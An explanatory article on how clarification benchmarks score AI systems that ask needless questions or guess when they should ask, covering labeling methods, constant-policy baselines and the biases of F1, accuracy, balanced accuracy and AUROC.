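# Scoring over-asking and under-asking in clarification benchmarks

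## The two errors and the parts of a clarification benchmark

A clarification benchmark tests whether an AI system asks its user a question when it needs to and proceeds without asking when it doesn't. People often leave information out of their requests, such as who "he" is or which data a report should use, and the system must then either ask or guess. The benchmark contains requests that nobody could carry out correctly without asking, and a well-built one also contains requests that need no question. Researchers have proposed many ways to score these tests, and several of them reward a system that cannot tell the two kinds of request apart.

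*CLAM* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2022), an early paper on clarification by large language models, gives the example of a user who wants to ask "On what date did Alan Bean land on the moon?" but types "When did he land on the moon?" The typed question is an ambiguous item, a test request that the benchmark's makers have labelled as needing a clarifying question because it has several readings or lacks a necessary fact. In this case, "he" could refer to several people. The intended question is its clear twin, a request they have labelled as answerable without clarification. The sales-report task in *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) has a version that lacks necessary facts, because the guidance on which data source to use and how to submit the result was deleted.

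Under-asking is answering or acting on a guess when a question was needed. Twelve men have walked on the moon, so the "he" in the short question is ambiguous. A system that answers 20 July 1969 has assumed, without saying so, that "he" is Neil Armstrong, and a user who meant Alan Bean gets a date four months too early. The system should have asked, "Who do you mean by 'he'?" Over-asking is asking a question that isn't needed, such as responding to the clear twin, which names Alan Bean, with "Which Alan Bean do you mean?" This only delays the user. Over-asking also includes asking more than is needed, such as following "Who is he?" with a question about time zones.

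| | Ambiguous item | Clear item |
|---|---|---|
| **System asks** | Needed question (true positive, TP): "Who is he?" | Over-asking (false positive, FP): "Which Alan Bean?" |
| **System does not ask** | Under-asking (false negative, FN): gives Armstrong's date | Direct answer (true negative, TN): gives Bean's date |

The labels in brackets come from statistics. "Positive" means the system asked, "negative" means it did not, and "true" or "false" shows whether that was the right choice. The table ignores the outcome, so a lucky guess on an ambiguous item still counts as under-asking. Lucky guesses are common. *When to Ask, When to Answer* (Khebour and Krishnaswamy, 2026) turns shopping dialogues into a game in which the system must identify the object a customer means. A model instructed never to ask still picked the right object in 40% of the cases that needed one question.

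Users have reason to mind both errors. The damage from under-asking is hard to see because, as Su and Cardie (2026) point out in *Knowing but Not Showing*, a best guess rests on hidden assumptions about what the user meant, and the mistake can carry over into whatever the user does next. Huang and colleagues measured something close to this in agents that carry out multi-step computer tasks. When they left the restrictions on what an agent was allowed to do out of the instructions, the agents finished the work in 77.5% of runs, compared with 77.0% with full instructions, but none of those finished runs had kept to the restrictions. This is a harsh test of asking, since an agent can hardly ask about a rule it has no cause to suspect, but the user still receives work that looks finished and is wrong.

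Needless questions interrupt users and delay their tasks. In its Model Spec, a public description of how it wants its models to behave, OpenAI (2025) told them to lean towards asking before potentially costly actions when in doubt, but to avoid "unnecessary or trivial clarifying questions". It also warned that repeated requests to confirm trivial actions could teach users to approve everything. OpenAI revised the document in October 2026, and according to thezvi's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the new text still tells the model to seek clarification as needed.

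There is some evidence that even good questions have drawbacks. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had 180 people use an assistant for everyday decisions such as choosing a smart lock. Half of them first answered two relevant questions about their preferences. These people were more satisfied, but they spent an average of 55 seconds reviewing the answer, compared with 81 seconds for the others, and accepted 52% of the faulty answers unchanged, compared with 39%. The experiment did not test needless questions, but it makes it hard to assume that any question has no drawbacks.

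### Precision, recall, harmonic mean and accuracy

Four measures recur in almost every scoring scheme, and a toy example can illustrate them. Suppose a test has ten requests, four of them ambiguous, and a system asks for clarification on five, including three of the ambiguous ones. Then TP = 3, FP = 2, FN = 1 and TN = 4.

Precision is the share of the system's questions that were needed, TP / (TP + FP), here 3/5 or 0.60. It falls when the system over-asks. Recall is the share of ambiguous items on which the system asked, TP / (TP + FN), here 3/4 or 0.75. It falls when the system under-asks. Accuracy is the share of all items on which the system correctly chose whether to ask or answer, (TP + TN) / (TP + FP + FN + TN), here 7/10 or 0.70.

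The harmonic mean of precision P and recall R, usually called F1, is 2PR / (P + R), which comes to 0.67 in the toy test. Researchers prefer it to the ordinary average because it stays close to the smaller of the two numbers. A system with a precision of 1.0 and a recall of 0.1 has an ordinary average of 0.55 but a harmonic mean of 0.18. For a system that never asks, precision is undefined because it requires dividing zero by zero. Researchers usually set F1 to zero in that case, as Khebour and Krishnaswamy do.

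Papers use "accuracy" for two different measures. In *CLEAT* (2026), which presents a method for training agents to clarify, "judgment accuracy" is the measure just defined, the share of right decisions about whether to ask. Khebour and Krishnaswamy use "accuracy" for the share of dialogues that end on the right object, however many questions were asked. "Answer accuracy" is a better name for this second measure. The two measures can move in opposite directions. One can also change without the other, since a needless question lowers judgment accuracy but leaves a correct answer correct.

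### What a benchmark consists of

The items in a clarification benchmark are test requests, which range from one-line trivia questions to multi-step computer tasks. Huang and colleagues took 48 such tasks and wrote one complete and six deficient versions of each. Each item has a label that records whether a clarifying question was needed. Some benchmark makers derive the labels by removing information from a clear request, and others collect human judgements. With either method, a wrong label causes good behaviour to be scored as an error.

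Human testers can answer the system's questions, but they are slow and expensive, so most interactive benchmarks use a simulated user, a program that holds the hidden information and replies in their place. Kuhn and colleagues gave a second language model the clear version of each question and let it supply the missing detail. Khebour and Krishnaswamy use a simpler script that looks up the true value of whichever property the system asked about, such as the brand or the price. Huang and colleagues don't simulate a user, and their agents get no reply. They use the same agent's runs on the complete version of the task to estimate how much a reply would have helped.

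A benchmark that scores only the decision to ask needs no simulated user. IN3, a public collection of vague and clear tasks, has no reference answers for checking results, so *When and What to Ask* (2026) uses it only to measure how often a model asks on the vague tasks and how often it responds without asking on the clear ones.

The next part is the judge, the rule or program that decides whether a reply counts as a question. For a model that had no instructions about the format of its replies, Khebour and Krishnaswamy counted any reply that ended with a question mark or began with a question word. Under this rule, a shop assistant that says it has put the black coat in the customer's cart and ends with "Is there anything else you need help with?" has asked a question. On their development set, the rule counted 368 opening replies as questions. The researchers classed 234 of them as offers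 and follow-ups of this kind, and only 6 as asking which object the customer meant. The model's over-asking rate of 45.5% on that set relies on the same rule, so a good part of its apparent excessive caution is polite offers of help.

A language model can judge more finely. Su and Cardie used one to mark separately whether each reply asked something and whether it answered, since a reply can do both: "20 July 1969, if you mean Armstrong; or did you have someone else in mind?" The four-outcome table has no cell for such replies. Their prompt counts them as asking, which seems right on an ambiguous item but rather severe on a clear one, where the user already has the answer and can ignore the rest. Such replies are also close to what OpenAI recommended for unclear requests, which was a safe guess that states its assumptions, with a question where appropriate. If a benchmark labels every reply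 either "asked" or "answered", the label it gives these replies can change a system's score considerably.

Judges of this kind also make mistakes. The judge used by Su and Cardie marked 99.5% of GPT-4.1's replies to unambiguous questions as answering, and none as refusing or asking. By the definitions in its prompt, it should then have marked 99.5% as pure answers, but it marked only 93.4%. That six-point gap is larger than any rate of asking they report, and most of those rates are below 1%. It doesn't overturn their finding that these older models seldom asked, but it makes small differences between the models hard to trust. Huang and colleagues used a narrower definition, an explicit request to the user or controller for task-relevant information or permission, and checked their language-model judge's labels against the records of what each agent had done.

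The last part is the score, which turns the labels and the judge's verdicts into a number. An item-level score records only whether the system asked anything in response to each request. A question-level score checks each question against a list of missing facts, so a system that asks three questions where one would do is penalized for the other two. *iPrefBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate a phone on the user's behalf, reports question-level figures. Some of the missing details in its tasks are in the user's history, and others only the user can supply. The best agent asked for 44.3% of the details that only the user could supply, and between 60% and 77% of the agents' questions were necessary, so the agents made both errors. Adding an explicit clarification phase raised recall and task success but lowered precision.

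### Two constant policies and four agents

Two simple policies are useful for checking any score. The constant asker asks on every item, and the constant guesser never asks. Neither has to read the request, so neither can have any ability to tell ambiguous items from clear ones, and a score that ranks either of them highly is measuring something other than that ability.

The rate of asking on ambiguous items, used alone, measures only how readily a method asks. The best method in *CLEAT* reaches 85.6%, while a method that always asks reaches 100%. Answer accuracy has a similar weakness because it reflects the benefit of the information collected but not the burden on the customer of answering questions. Khebour and Krishnaswamy ran a policy that asks exactly once on every item, and it ended on the right object 89.2% of the time. A policy that asked only when the model was unsure scored lower,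 at 84.5%, although it asked no questions of customers whose requests were clear.

The constant guesser, by contrast, does well mainly because of the mix of test items. In the same experiment, it found the right object 79.2% of the time, slightly more often than the untrained model that did ask questions (78.2%). Over two thirds of the test requests were clear, with only one possible object, so a policy that never asks was bound to be right on most of the test.

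Always asking is a good policy if questions don't burden the user, and never asking is a good policy if wrong guesses do no harm. When a constant policy ranks first, the ranking may therefore be correct given the burden and harm that the benchmark's makers assumed. Such a benchmark still cannot show which systems are good at deciding when to ask.

The worked examples use one invented test of 100 requests, 30 ambiguous and 70 clear, so the share of ambiguous items, π, is 0.3. That is close to the 31% in Khebour and Krishnaswamy's test set, but other researchers have chosen very different mixes. In Su and Cardie's sample, 57.5% of the questions are ambiguous, and in Huang and colleagues' benchmark, six of every seven task versions are deficient in some way.

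Four agents take the test: the two constant policies, a coin-flipper and a selective agent. The coin-flipper asks at random on half of the ambiguous requests and half of the clear ones, so it makes both errors. The selective agent asks on 24 of the 30 ambiguous requests and 7 of the 70 clear ones. A score that measures the decision to ask should put the selective agent well ahead of the other three.

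| Agent | Needed questions (TP) | Over-asking (FP) | Under-asking (FN) | Direct answers (TN) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant asker | 30 | 70 | 0 | 0 |
| Constant guesser | 0 | 0 | 30 | 70 |
| Coin-flipper | 15 | 35 | 15 | 35 |
| Selective agent | 24 | 7 | 6 | 63 |

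## Deciding which requests needed a question

The comparison of the four agents assumes that 30 of the 100 requests are ambiguous and 70 are clear. In a real benchmark, someone has to decide whether each request is ambiguous. Benchmark makers have used five main methods: asking people to rate requests, listing the possible readings, deleting facts from clear requests, running agents to see whether they fail, and checking whether a guess satisfied the user. These methods often disagree, mostly because some test whether a request has several readings and others test whether going ahead without a question does any harm.

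### Ratings and lists of readings

*Building and Evaluating Open-Domain Dialogue Corpora with Clarifying Questions* (Aliannejadi, Kiseleva and colleagues, 2021) describes ClariQ, a dataset of requests to a search assistant, each rated from 1 to 4 for how much it needs clarification. Experts wrote the requests from the keywords of about 300 topics in a long-running test of search engines. Two annotators rated each request, and a third decided where they disagreed. "What is average charitable donation?" received a 1, "How to prepare for the GMAT?" a 2, "What is von Willebrand Disease?" a 3 and "I'm looking for information on worm" a 4. The annotators agreed well, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.78, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

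Item-level scoring requires two classes, so researchers split the rating scale in the middle. Arabzadeh, Seifikar and Clarke (2022), in *Unsupervised Question Clarity Prediction Through Retrieved Item Coherency*, treated ratings of 1 and 2 as clear and 3 and 4 as ambiguous, and Kuhn and colleagues did the same. This split puts requests rated 2 and 3 in opposite classes and removes the distinction between those rated 3 and 4.

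The cut produces some odd labels. Hugging Face's *conv_ai_3*, a page that documents the dataset, lists the request "I want to know about appraisals" with a rating of 2, which makes it a clear item. But one user behind this request wants nearby companies that appraise homes, and another wants to know about jewelry. An agent that asks "What kind of appraisal?" is still labeled as over-asking. An agent that simply explains what von Willebrand disease is gets labeled as under-asking, although a general explanation would probably suit most people who ask. The raters may have had good reasons for both ratings, but as labels for whether to ask a question, they seem reversed.

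Ratings also depend on what the raters think they are rating. Aliannejadi, Kiseleva and colleagues first described ClariQ in *ConvAI3* (2020), where they defined an ambiguous question as one with more than one possible answer. Most of the collection would probably meet that definition, since 250 of its 298 topics have several meanings or subtopics. Agreement can also be lower than in ClariQ. For *Towards Better Requirements from the Crowd* (2025), two annotators looked for ambiguous and incomplete passages in requests for new software features. They spent 15 to 20 minutes on each request and met weekly to discuss the guidelines, but their kappa was only 0.61 for ambiguity and 0.64 for incompleteness.

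The second method replaces the rating with a search for multiple answers. For the dataset behind *AmbigQA* (Min, Michael and colleagues, 2020), paid workers took 14,042 questions that people had typed into Google, searched Wikipedia for every plausible answer, and rewrote the question once for each answer they found. A question with two or more answers counts as ambiguous. One example is "When did harry potter and the sorcerer's stone movie come out?" The film premiered in London on 4 November 2001 and reached cinemas on 16 November, so the question has two answers even though it looks clear.

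Much of the ambiguity in this dataset is of this subtle kind and becomes visible only after some research, so the number of questions labeled ambiguous depends on how hard the workers looked. When Min and colleagues compared the lists of answers that two workers had written independently, the F1 was only 60.8 out of 100. For the development questions, two workers searched and a third usually reviewed their lists, and 51% of the questions were labeled ambiguous. For the training questions, one worker searched without review, and 47% were labeled ambiguous. The number also depends on the rule for combining the workers' lists. *ASQA* (2022), a later dataset built on this one, counts 7,207 questions that at least one annotator found ambiguous. Min and colleagues used the shortest accepted list where the lists differed, and their percentages imply roughly 6,900.

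Workers can also find too many readings. In *What Is a Clarification?*, Tang, Tomov and colleagues (2026) checked some of these questions by hand and rejected "What is the latest version of iPhone software?" The dataset treats it as ambiguous because the workers wrote separate versions of the question for 2017, 2016 and June 2014, but the question has only one answer at any given time. The error probably comes from the instructions, which told workers to rewrite questions that depend on the date for up to three recent events. Tang and colleagues also rejected "When did the Winter Olympic Games begin and where?", whose two supposed readings are the two halves of the question.

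These labels have since been used to test asking, which Min and colleagues did not intend. Their task was to give every answer, each paired with its own question, and they presented this as an alternative to prolonging the search with clarifying questions. Su and Cardie used the labels to test whether models recognize ambiguity. Most models did reasonably well on the ambiguous questions, often getting 60% to 80% right, but noticeably worse on the unambiguous ones. Su and Cardie conclude that many models lean towards calling questions ambiguous. That may be right, but in some of the apparent errors on unambiguous questions, the models could have noticed readings that the workers missed.

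### Deleted facts and trial runs

The third method, used by Kuhn et al. and Huang et al., is to delete something from a clear request, so that the benchmark's makers know exactly which fact is missing. Sometimes the agent can also tell what is missing. In one of Huang et al.'s tasks, which was to filter bank transactions, an agent asked which company to look for, where to write the result and in what format.

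But deleting words does not always delete information. *LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a method for turning complete computer tasks into incomplete ones, includes a payroll example. In the original task, the agent must calculate each employee's total earnings from an attendance file and a list of salary rates, then create a spreadsheet with the columns "Name" and "Total Earnings". The shortened version leaves out the instruction to calculate. The expected question is "What calculation should I perform with the attendance and salary data?", but the two files and the column heading make the answer fairly obvious. If the deletion alone decided the label, an agent that worked this out and finished the payroll would be marked as under-asking.

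The missing fact may also be elsewhere in the conversation. *A Small Model Asks Better* (2026) labels the question "How did the fast food chain establish a significant presence in the US?" as ambiguous because the accompanying documents describe several chains. In a conversation about one chain, the same question would need no clarification. The paper's dataset includes clear items like this that look ambiguous out of context. They are useful because an agent that reacts only to vague wording will ask needless questions about them.

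Pu and colleagues run trials to deal with gaps that an agent could guess. A language model first identifies pieces of information it could remove from a task. It estimates how much a wrong value would harm the task (criticality) and how easily an agent could recover the right one (guessability), scoring each as 0, 0.5 or 1. The product criticality × (1 − guessability) ranks the pieces, so a file name that only the user knows comes above a colour that hardly matters. After the deletion, an agent attempts the shortened task several times. The end state of each attempt is the list of checkpoints the agent did and did not pass. The number of successes and the number of different end states determine the class.

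| Class | Successful trials | Different end states |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome-critical | None | Any number, unless the item is a new task |
| Divergent | At least one | More than one |
| Benign | At least one | One, so every trial succeeds |
| New task | None | One, and the result fulfils the shortened request |

The "new task" class covers deletions that leave a complete request behind. If "Find me all users between the age of 18-34" becomes "Find me all users", every agent will list all the users and fail the original checkpoints, but an agent would have no reason to ask about age. Since agents might also fail identically because they all made the same wrong assumption, a language-model judge reads the shortened request and the agents' final replies. It accepts the item as a new task only if every trial reached the same answer and that answer completes the request without further assumptions.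 Pu and colleagues discard these items.

The 233 shortened versions came from 13 office tasks. In trials, 146 proved outcome-critical, 54 divergent, 15 benign and 18 new tasks. Agents could reliably do without the deleted information only in the 15 benign versions. Still, counting every deletion as a reason to ask would have mislabeled both the benign versions and the new tasks, which together make up 33 of the 233, or 14%. It is harder to decide whether the 54 divergent versions needed a question, because agents sometimes succeed on them without asking, and the answer depends on how bad the failures are.

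In a trial, an agent can also fail because the task is too hard, whatever the instructions leave out. For two of their three task sources, Pu and colleagues guarded against this by keeping only tasks that all their reference models could complete with full instructions. The office tasks, their third source, were too hard for that rule. Even with full instructions and three attempts, the five models they tested completed only 45% to 63% of the tasks behind the outcome-critical office items, so some failures on those items may have little to do with the missing fact.

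The way information is withheld also changes the labels. When Pu and colleagues replaced the information with vague phrases such as "the file" instead of deleting it, the number of outcome-critical versions rose from 146 to 173. They suggest that vague phrases lead agents to make confident assumptions, whereas missing information is easier to notice.

The labels also don't fit all models equally well. Without a user to ask, GPT-5.2 never succeeded on the 31 outcome-critical items from a set of programming tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded on 45% of them within three attempts, so the missing information was evidently not critical for Sonnet on many of these items.

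### Satisfied users and harmless ambiguity

Kim, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Deciding Whether to Ask Clarifying Questions in Large-Scale Spoken Language Understanding*, used the reactions of real users to decide which requests needed a question. They worked on Amazon's Alexa, which often has several interpretations of what it heard. Suppose a user asks for a 15-minute timer and the system can't distinguish 15 from 50. A question is unnecessary if the system's best guess is 15, because the timer would be right anyway, but necessary if its best guess is 50. The speech and the uncertainty are the same in both cases, so the need for a question depends on whether the guess is right.

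Kim and colleagues had millions of utterances, too many to label by hand, so they used a program that judges whether a response was satisfactory from the user's request, the system's response and what the user says next. An ambiguous request needs a question only if the response was unsatisfactory, which they estimated was true of about 23% of ambiguous requests. The proportion varied greatly with the kind of ambiguity. In their test data, it was about 17% where the system had heard two similar words and 61% where the end of the request was missing ("Turn on the").

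These labels come closest to measuring whether a question would have helped, but they have two weaknesses. First, they depend on luck. If the system hears 100 timer requests that sound equally uncertain and guesses right on 77, then 77 are labeled clear and 23 ambiguous. No system can tell the two groups apart from the sound alone, so even the best possible policy makes errors. Second, satisfaction is a poor guide when users can't check the answer. Someone who asks for 15 minutes and hears "50 minutes" will object, but someone who wanted Alan Bean's landing date and gets Neil Armstrong's may be satisfied.

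The Alexa figures still show that a request can have two readings and need no question. This can happen when one reading is much more likely than the other. Most people who type "When did he land on the moon?" with no further context probably mean Armstrong. If a benchmark creates that question by removing Alan Bean's name, the example represents a rather unusual user. Asking which astronaut they mean is right for that user, but it would annoy most other people who type the same words.

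An ambiguous request may also need no question because either answer, or both together, would do. The AmbigQA data include "Who plays the white queen in alice through the looking glass?", which has two answers because Amelia Crouch plays the young queen and Anne Hathaway the adult. Arabzadeh and colleagues point out that ClariQ's raters might not have considered this ambiguous, since a reply can simply give both names. A reply can also give both answers to "Is red bell pepper a fruit or vegetable?", which Tang and colleagues kept in their corrected set of ambiguous questions because the botanical and culinary answers differ. Their corrections make the lists of readings more accurate, but the lists still don't label which requests need a question.

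*Referential ambiguity and clarification requests* (2025), which compares people with language models, found that people do not commonly ask when language is ambiguous, and that most of the ambiguity appeared to be deliberate, to keep conversation efficient. When people did ask, they mostly acted first and then checked that they had done the right thing. The study did not measure how useful more questions would have been, so it can't prove that people ask often enough. But a benchmark that labels every ambiguous request as needing a question requires more questions than people normally ask each other.

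### Ambiguity that depends on the model

The results for GPT-5.2 and Sonnet raise the possibility that no single label is right for all models. Tang and colleagues formalize this idea. Their example is "Who voiced the snake in the Jungle Book?", for which the answer is Sterling Holloway in the 1967 film and Scarlett Johansson in the 2016 film. In their terms, the world answer support, W(x), is the set of all correct answers to a question x, and the question is world-ambiguous if W(x) contains more than one answer. The model-realizable support, M(x), is the part of W(x) that a particular model knows. A model that knows the cast of both films has two answers in M(x), and a model that knows only the newer film has one. Tang and colleagues argue that the second model has no alternative it can act on.

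To count a model's readings they first define a clarification, by which they mean a rewritten question that expresses one reading. It must meet three conditions:

- Uniqueness: the rewritten question has exactly one answer. "Who voiced the snake in the 1967 animated film?" qualifies.
- Faithfulness: this answer is also a correct answer to the original question. "Who voiced Mowgli in the 1967 film?" has one answer, but it is an answer to something else.
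- Answer equivalence: two rewritten questions with the same answer count as the same clarification, however different their wording.

If every correct answer also has at least one such clarification, each answer matches exactly one group of equivalent clarifications, so counting answers is the same as counting readings. This works quite well for deciding whether to ask, because two readings that lead to the same answer count as one and give no reason to ask.

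CircleClar estimates whether a request needs a question by testing the model's own candidate answers. It prompts the model six times to list all plausible answers and pools the lists. For each candidate, the model writes a clarified question that should lead to it, then answers that question ten times. The candidate stays if it is the most frequent answer and appears at least six times. An invented answer will often fail this test because the model can't reproduce it from the clarified question. The model should abstain if no candidate survives, answer if one does, and ask a clarifying question if two or more do.

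To build reference sets, Tang and colleagues checked which of the annotated clarified questions each model could answer reliably. Larger models could answer more of them, but even the strongest fell far short of answering them all. CircleClar matched the reference sets better than the alternatives in seven of twelve combinations of model and dataset, with the clearest advantage for smaller models. For GPT-5.5 on the corrected questions, an earlier method that also generates clarifications had an F1 of 77.9, against 68.9 for CircleClar. Most existing ways of detecting ambiguity did little better than chance at predicting whether a question was ambiguous for a given model, although earlier work had found that they detect world ambiguity well.

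A benchmark for all models could give each model its own labels, but then a model that always guesses could score well because it knows little. For example, a model might know exactly one correct answer to every question in a test. None of the questions would be ambiguous for this model, so it would earn a perfect score by never asking, even though every user who meant the other film would get the wrong actor. Each model would also have its own share of ambiguous items, which makes scores hard to compare.

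Tang and colleagues also acknowledge that M(x) leaves out readings that a model can identify but can't answer. A model might be able to identify two Jungle Book films but give the cast of only one. Asking which film the user means would still be sensible, since the model could then look up the answer or tell the user that it can't answer.

It therefore seems better for a shared benchmark to keep one label per request, based on what the user needs. The drawback is that some failures counted as under-asking will come from missing knowledge, which training a model to ask more often would not fix. Benchmark makers can measure missing knowledge separately by giving each model the clarified versions of the ambiguous items, as Tang and colleagues did for their reference sets.

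### What wrong labels do to the scores

Any labeling method will get some labels wrong, and sometimes many. For *AmbiSteer* (2026), an annotator rechecked 1,928 questions about images from ClearVQA, a dataset of supposedly ambiguous questions. Only 995 (51.6%) were ambiguous, 633 (32.8%) were clear, and the rest were uncertain or of poor quality. If the 1,628 questions found to be ambiguous or clear were scored with ClearVQA's original labels, a perfect agent would ask about the 995 ambiguous ones and be marked as under-asking on the other 39%, while an agent that always asked would be marked as making no errors.

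The opposite error, labeling ambiguous items as clear, makes good agents look too cautious. Suppose that in the invented test, the annotators overlooked a reading in 7 of the 70 items they labeled clear. A perfect agent asks on these 7 items as well as the 30 labeled ambiguous. Its apparent over-asking rate is 7/70, or 10%, although it never asked a needless question. Its precision falls from 1.0 to 30/37, or 0.81, and its accuracy from 100% to 93%. The same error helps the constant guesser, which appears to be right on 70 items when it is right on only 63.

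An error rate of 10% is plausible. In the AmbigQA data, 53% of the training questions have a single answer, compared with 49% of the more carefully checked development questions. If the two sets are otherwise alike, about 4 of every 53 "clear" labels in the training set are wrong, or roughly 8%.

The selective agent asks questions on 7 of the 70 items labeled clear. If 7 of the 70 are actually ambiguous, and the agent asks on 80% of ambiguous requests regardless of their label, then about 5 or 6 of its 7 questions were necessary. Its real over-asking rate would be about 2% instead of 10%.

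Now suppose that 6 of the 30 items labeled ambiguous are also mislabeled and are actually clear. A perfect agent asks on the other 24 and on the 7 ambiguous items that the labels missed. Scored against the labels, it has 24 needed questions, 7 cases of over-asking, 6 of under-asking and 63 direct answers, the same results as the selective agent. No formula applied to these four numbers can distinguish a perfect agent from one that makes 13 mistakes. To tell them apart, someone has to reread the 13 requests on which the agent and the labels disagree.

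## Scoring whether the system asked on each item

An item-level score uses only four counts: needed questions (TP), needless questions (FP), missing questions (FN) and direct answers to unambiguous items (TN). If the labels are correct, the scores for always asking and never asking are determined by π, the share of ambiguous items, which the benchmark's makers choose.

### What the constant policies earn

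A test of N items has πN ambiguous items and (1 − π)N clear ones. The constant asker asks on all of them, so TP = πN, FP = (1 − π)N, and FN and TN are both zero. Its recall is 1 and its precision is πN/N, or π. Its accuracy is also π, since it is right only on the ambiguous items. Its F1, 2PR/(P + R), is therefore 2π/(1 + π).

For the constant guesser, TP and FP are zero, FN = πN and TN = (1 − π)N. Its accuracy is 1 − π and its recall is 0. Its precision is 0/0, so its F1 is set to 0 by convention. *Remember, Verify, or Ask?* (2026), which tests what assistants do with remembered information, follows this convention and sets precision to zero for any action a model never chooses. *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score* (Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy, 2014) writes F1 directly in counts, as 2TP/(2TP + FP + FN). This version needs no convention because the constant guesser gets 0/(πN),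 which is 0 as long as the test has at least one ambiguous item.

Published tests differ widely in π. IN3, a collection of vague and clear tasks from *Tell Me More!* (Qian, He and colleagues, 2024), is among the most lopsided, with 95 vague tasks and 13 clear ones in its test set.

| Test | π | Constant asker, accuracy | Constant asker, F1 | Constant guesser, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only clear items | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
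| Invented test | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.46 | 0.70 |
| Khebour and Krishnaswamy | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.48 | 0.69 |
| Su and Cardie | 0.575 | 0.575 | 0.73 | 0.425 |
| Huang and colleagues | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.14 |
| Qian and colleagues (IN3) | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.12 |
| Only ambiguous items | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

If every test item is ambiguous, a system that always asks gets a perfect score on every measure. If every item is clear, a system that never asks gets perfect accuracy. F1 is not useful when every item is clear, because it is zero for any system that asks even once and undefined for one that never asks.

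IN3 comes close enough to the all-ambiguous case for this to matter. Its vague tasks, such as "Locate the best yoga class in my city", come with lists of missing details that human annotators graded by importance. Qian and colleagues trained a small model, Mistral-Interact, to ask about such details, and measured how often it correctly judged whether a task was vague. It was right on 85.2% of the tasks, GPT-4 on 82.4% and Llama 2 on 79.6%. A program that calls every task vague would have been right on 88.0%, more than any model they tested. In a preliminary trial on ten tasks, Llama 2 could not recognize clear goals and kept asking for unnecessary details, but this fault lowered its score only slightly because the test has so few clear tasks.

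Mistral-Interact made 16 errors. Only 13 tasks are clear, so at least three of the errors were vague tasks it judged clear, but the accuracy figure doesn't show how the other 13 errors were divided between vague and clear tasks. Judgment accuracy on this test also doesn't show that the model has some skill the constant program lacks. Its questions covered 72% of the most important missing details, compared with 75% for GPT-4.

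### Why F1 and accuracy fail in opposite directions

The four agents from the invented test, with its 30 ambiguous and 70 clear requests, score as follows.

| Agent | Precision | Recall | F1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant asker | 0.30 | 1.00 | 0.46 | 0.30 |
| Constant guesser | 0 (by convention) | 0 | 0 | 0.70 |
| Coin-flipper | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.375 | 0.50 |
| Selective agent | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.87 |

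The selective agent ranks first on both F1 and accuracy. Below it, the agent that always asks scores higher than the agent that always guesses on F1 but lower on accuracy, although neither reads the requests.

F1 favors asking, whatever the mix of clear and ambiguous requests, because its formula doesn't contain TN. The selective agent's 63 direct answers add nothing to its F1, and an agent that never asks scores zero. Accuracy gives every item the same weight, so it leans towards the larger class, which here is the 70 clear requests. On a test with 70 ambiguous and 30 clear requests, accuracy would favor the constant asker instead.

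Lipton and colleagues proved that if a system can't tell the items apart, its expected F1 is highest when it calls every item positive, however rare positives are. An agent that asks at random on a fraction q of all requests has precision π and recall q, so its F1 is about 2πq/(π + q), which rises with q. On the invented test, asking on a random tenth of the requests gives an F1 of 0.15, asking on half gives 0.375 and asking on all of them gives 0.46.

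The same paper also has a result for systems that have some idea which requests are ambiguous. Suppose a system attaches a correct probability to each request, so that 40% of the requests it rates at 40% really are ambiguous. To maximize F1, it should ask whenever the probability is at least half of the best F1 it can achieve. A system that can reach 0.8 should ask from 40% upwards. One that can reach only 0.5 should ask from 25% upwards, even though three out of four questions at that threshold are needless. So the worse a system is at telling requests apart, the more F1 rewards it for asking needless questions. The threshold also depends on the other requests in the test, so a request with a 30% chance of being ambiguous warrants a question in a hard test but not in an easy one. To maximize accuracy, the system should always ask from 50% upwards.

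These preferences can rank a constant policy above an agent with real skill. An agent that asks only eight questions on the invented test, all of them needed, has perfect precision but a recall of 8/30, so its F1 is 0.42, below the constant asker's 0.46. An agent that asks on all 30 ambiguous requests and on 31 of the clear ones has an accuracy of 0.69, just below the constant guesser's 0.70.

One partial fix is to compute F1 twice, once with asking as the positive class and once with not asking, and average the two scores. *Remember, Verify, or Ask?* averages F1 over its four possible actions in the same way and calls the result macro-F1. On the invented test, the two-class average is 0.23 for the constant asker, 0.41 for the constant guesser, 0.48 for the coin-flipper and 0.85 for the selective agent. Both constant policies now rank below the coin-flipper, but their scores still change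 with π.

Another repair is to define a needed question more strictly. *When Search Agents Should Ask* (2026) tests agents that search for information over several steps, some of which contain a deliberately planted ambiguity. A question at such a step counts as a true positive only if it targets that ambiguity, and otherwise the step counts as under-asking. An agent that asks "Could you tell me more?" at every step would have hardly any true positives and an F1 near zero. The paper reports F1 alongside accuracy because ambiguous and clear steps are unevenly distributed. But F1 is also affected by this imbalance, because an agent that asks a well-aimed question at every step, including all the clear ones, still scores 2π/(1 + π), where π is the share of steps that are ambiguous.

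### Balanced accuracy and AUROC

Balanced accuracy is the average of recall, the share of ambiguous items on which the system asks, and specificity, the share of clear items that it answers directly, TN/(TN + FP). The constant asker gets (1 + 0)/2 and the constant guesser gets (0 + 1)/2, so both score 0.5. An agent that asks at random on a fraction q of requests gets (q + (1 − q))/2 on average, which is also 0.5. The selective agent gets (0.8 + 0.9)/2, or 0.85.

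Each rate is computed from only one class, so π drops out. *Master your Metrics with Calibration* (Siblini et al., 2019) illustrates the difference by removing a random half of the positive examples from a test. Recall and the false positive rate stay the same, but precision falls. If the invented test lost 15 of its ambiguous requests, the selective agent would ask on 12 of the remaining 15 and still on 7 of the 70 clear ones. Its precision would fall from 0.77 to 0.63 and its F1 from 0.79 to 0.71, while its balanced accuracy would stay at 0.85.

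AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is for systems that give each request a number, such as an estimated probability that it needs a question. The system asks when the number is above a threshold, so lowering the threshold raises both its recall and its over-asking rate. The curve plots recall against the over-asking rate for every threshold. The area under it equals the chance that a randomly chosen ambiguous item has a higher number than a randomly chosen clear one, with ties counting as half. A constant policy gives every item the same number, so every comparison is a tie and its AUROC is 0.5.

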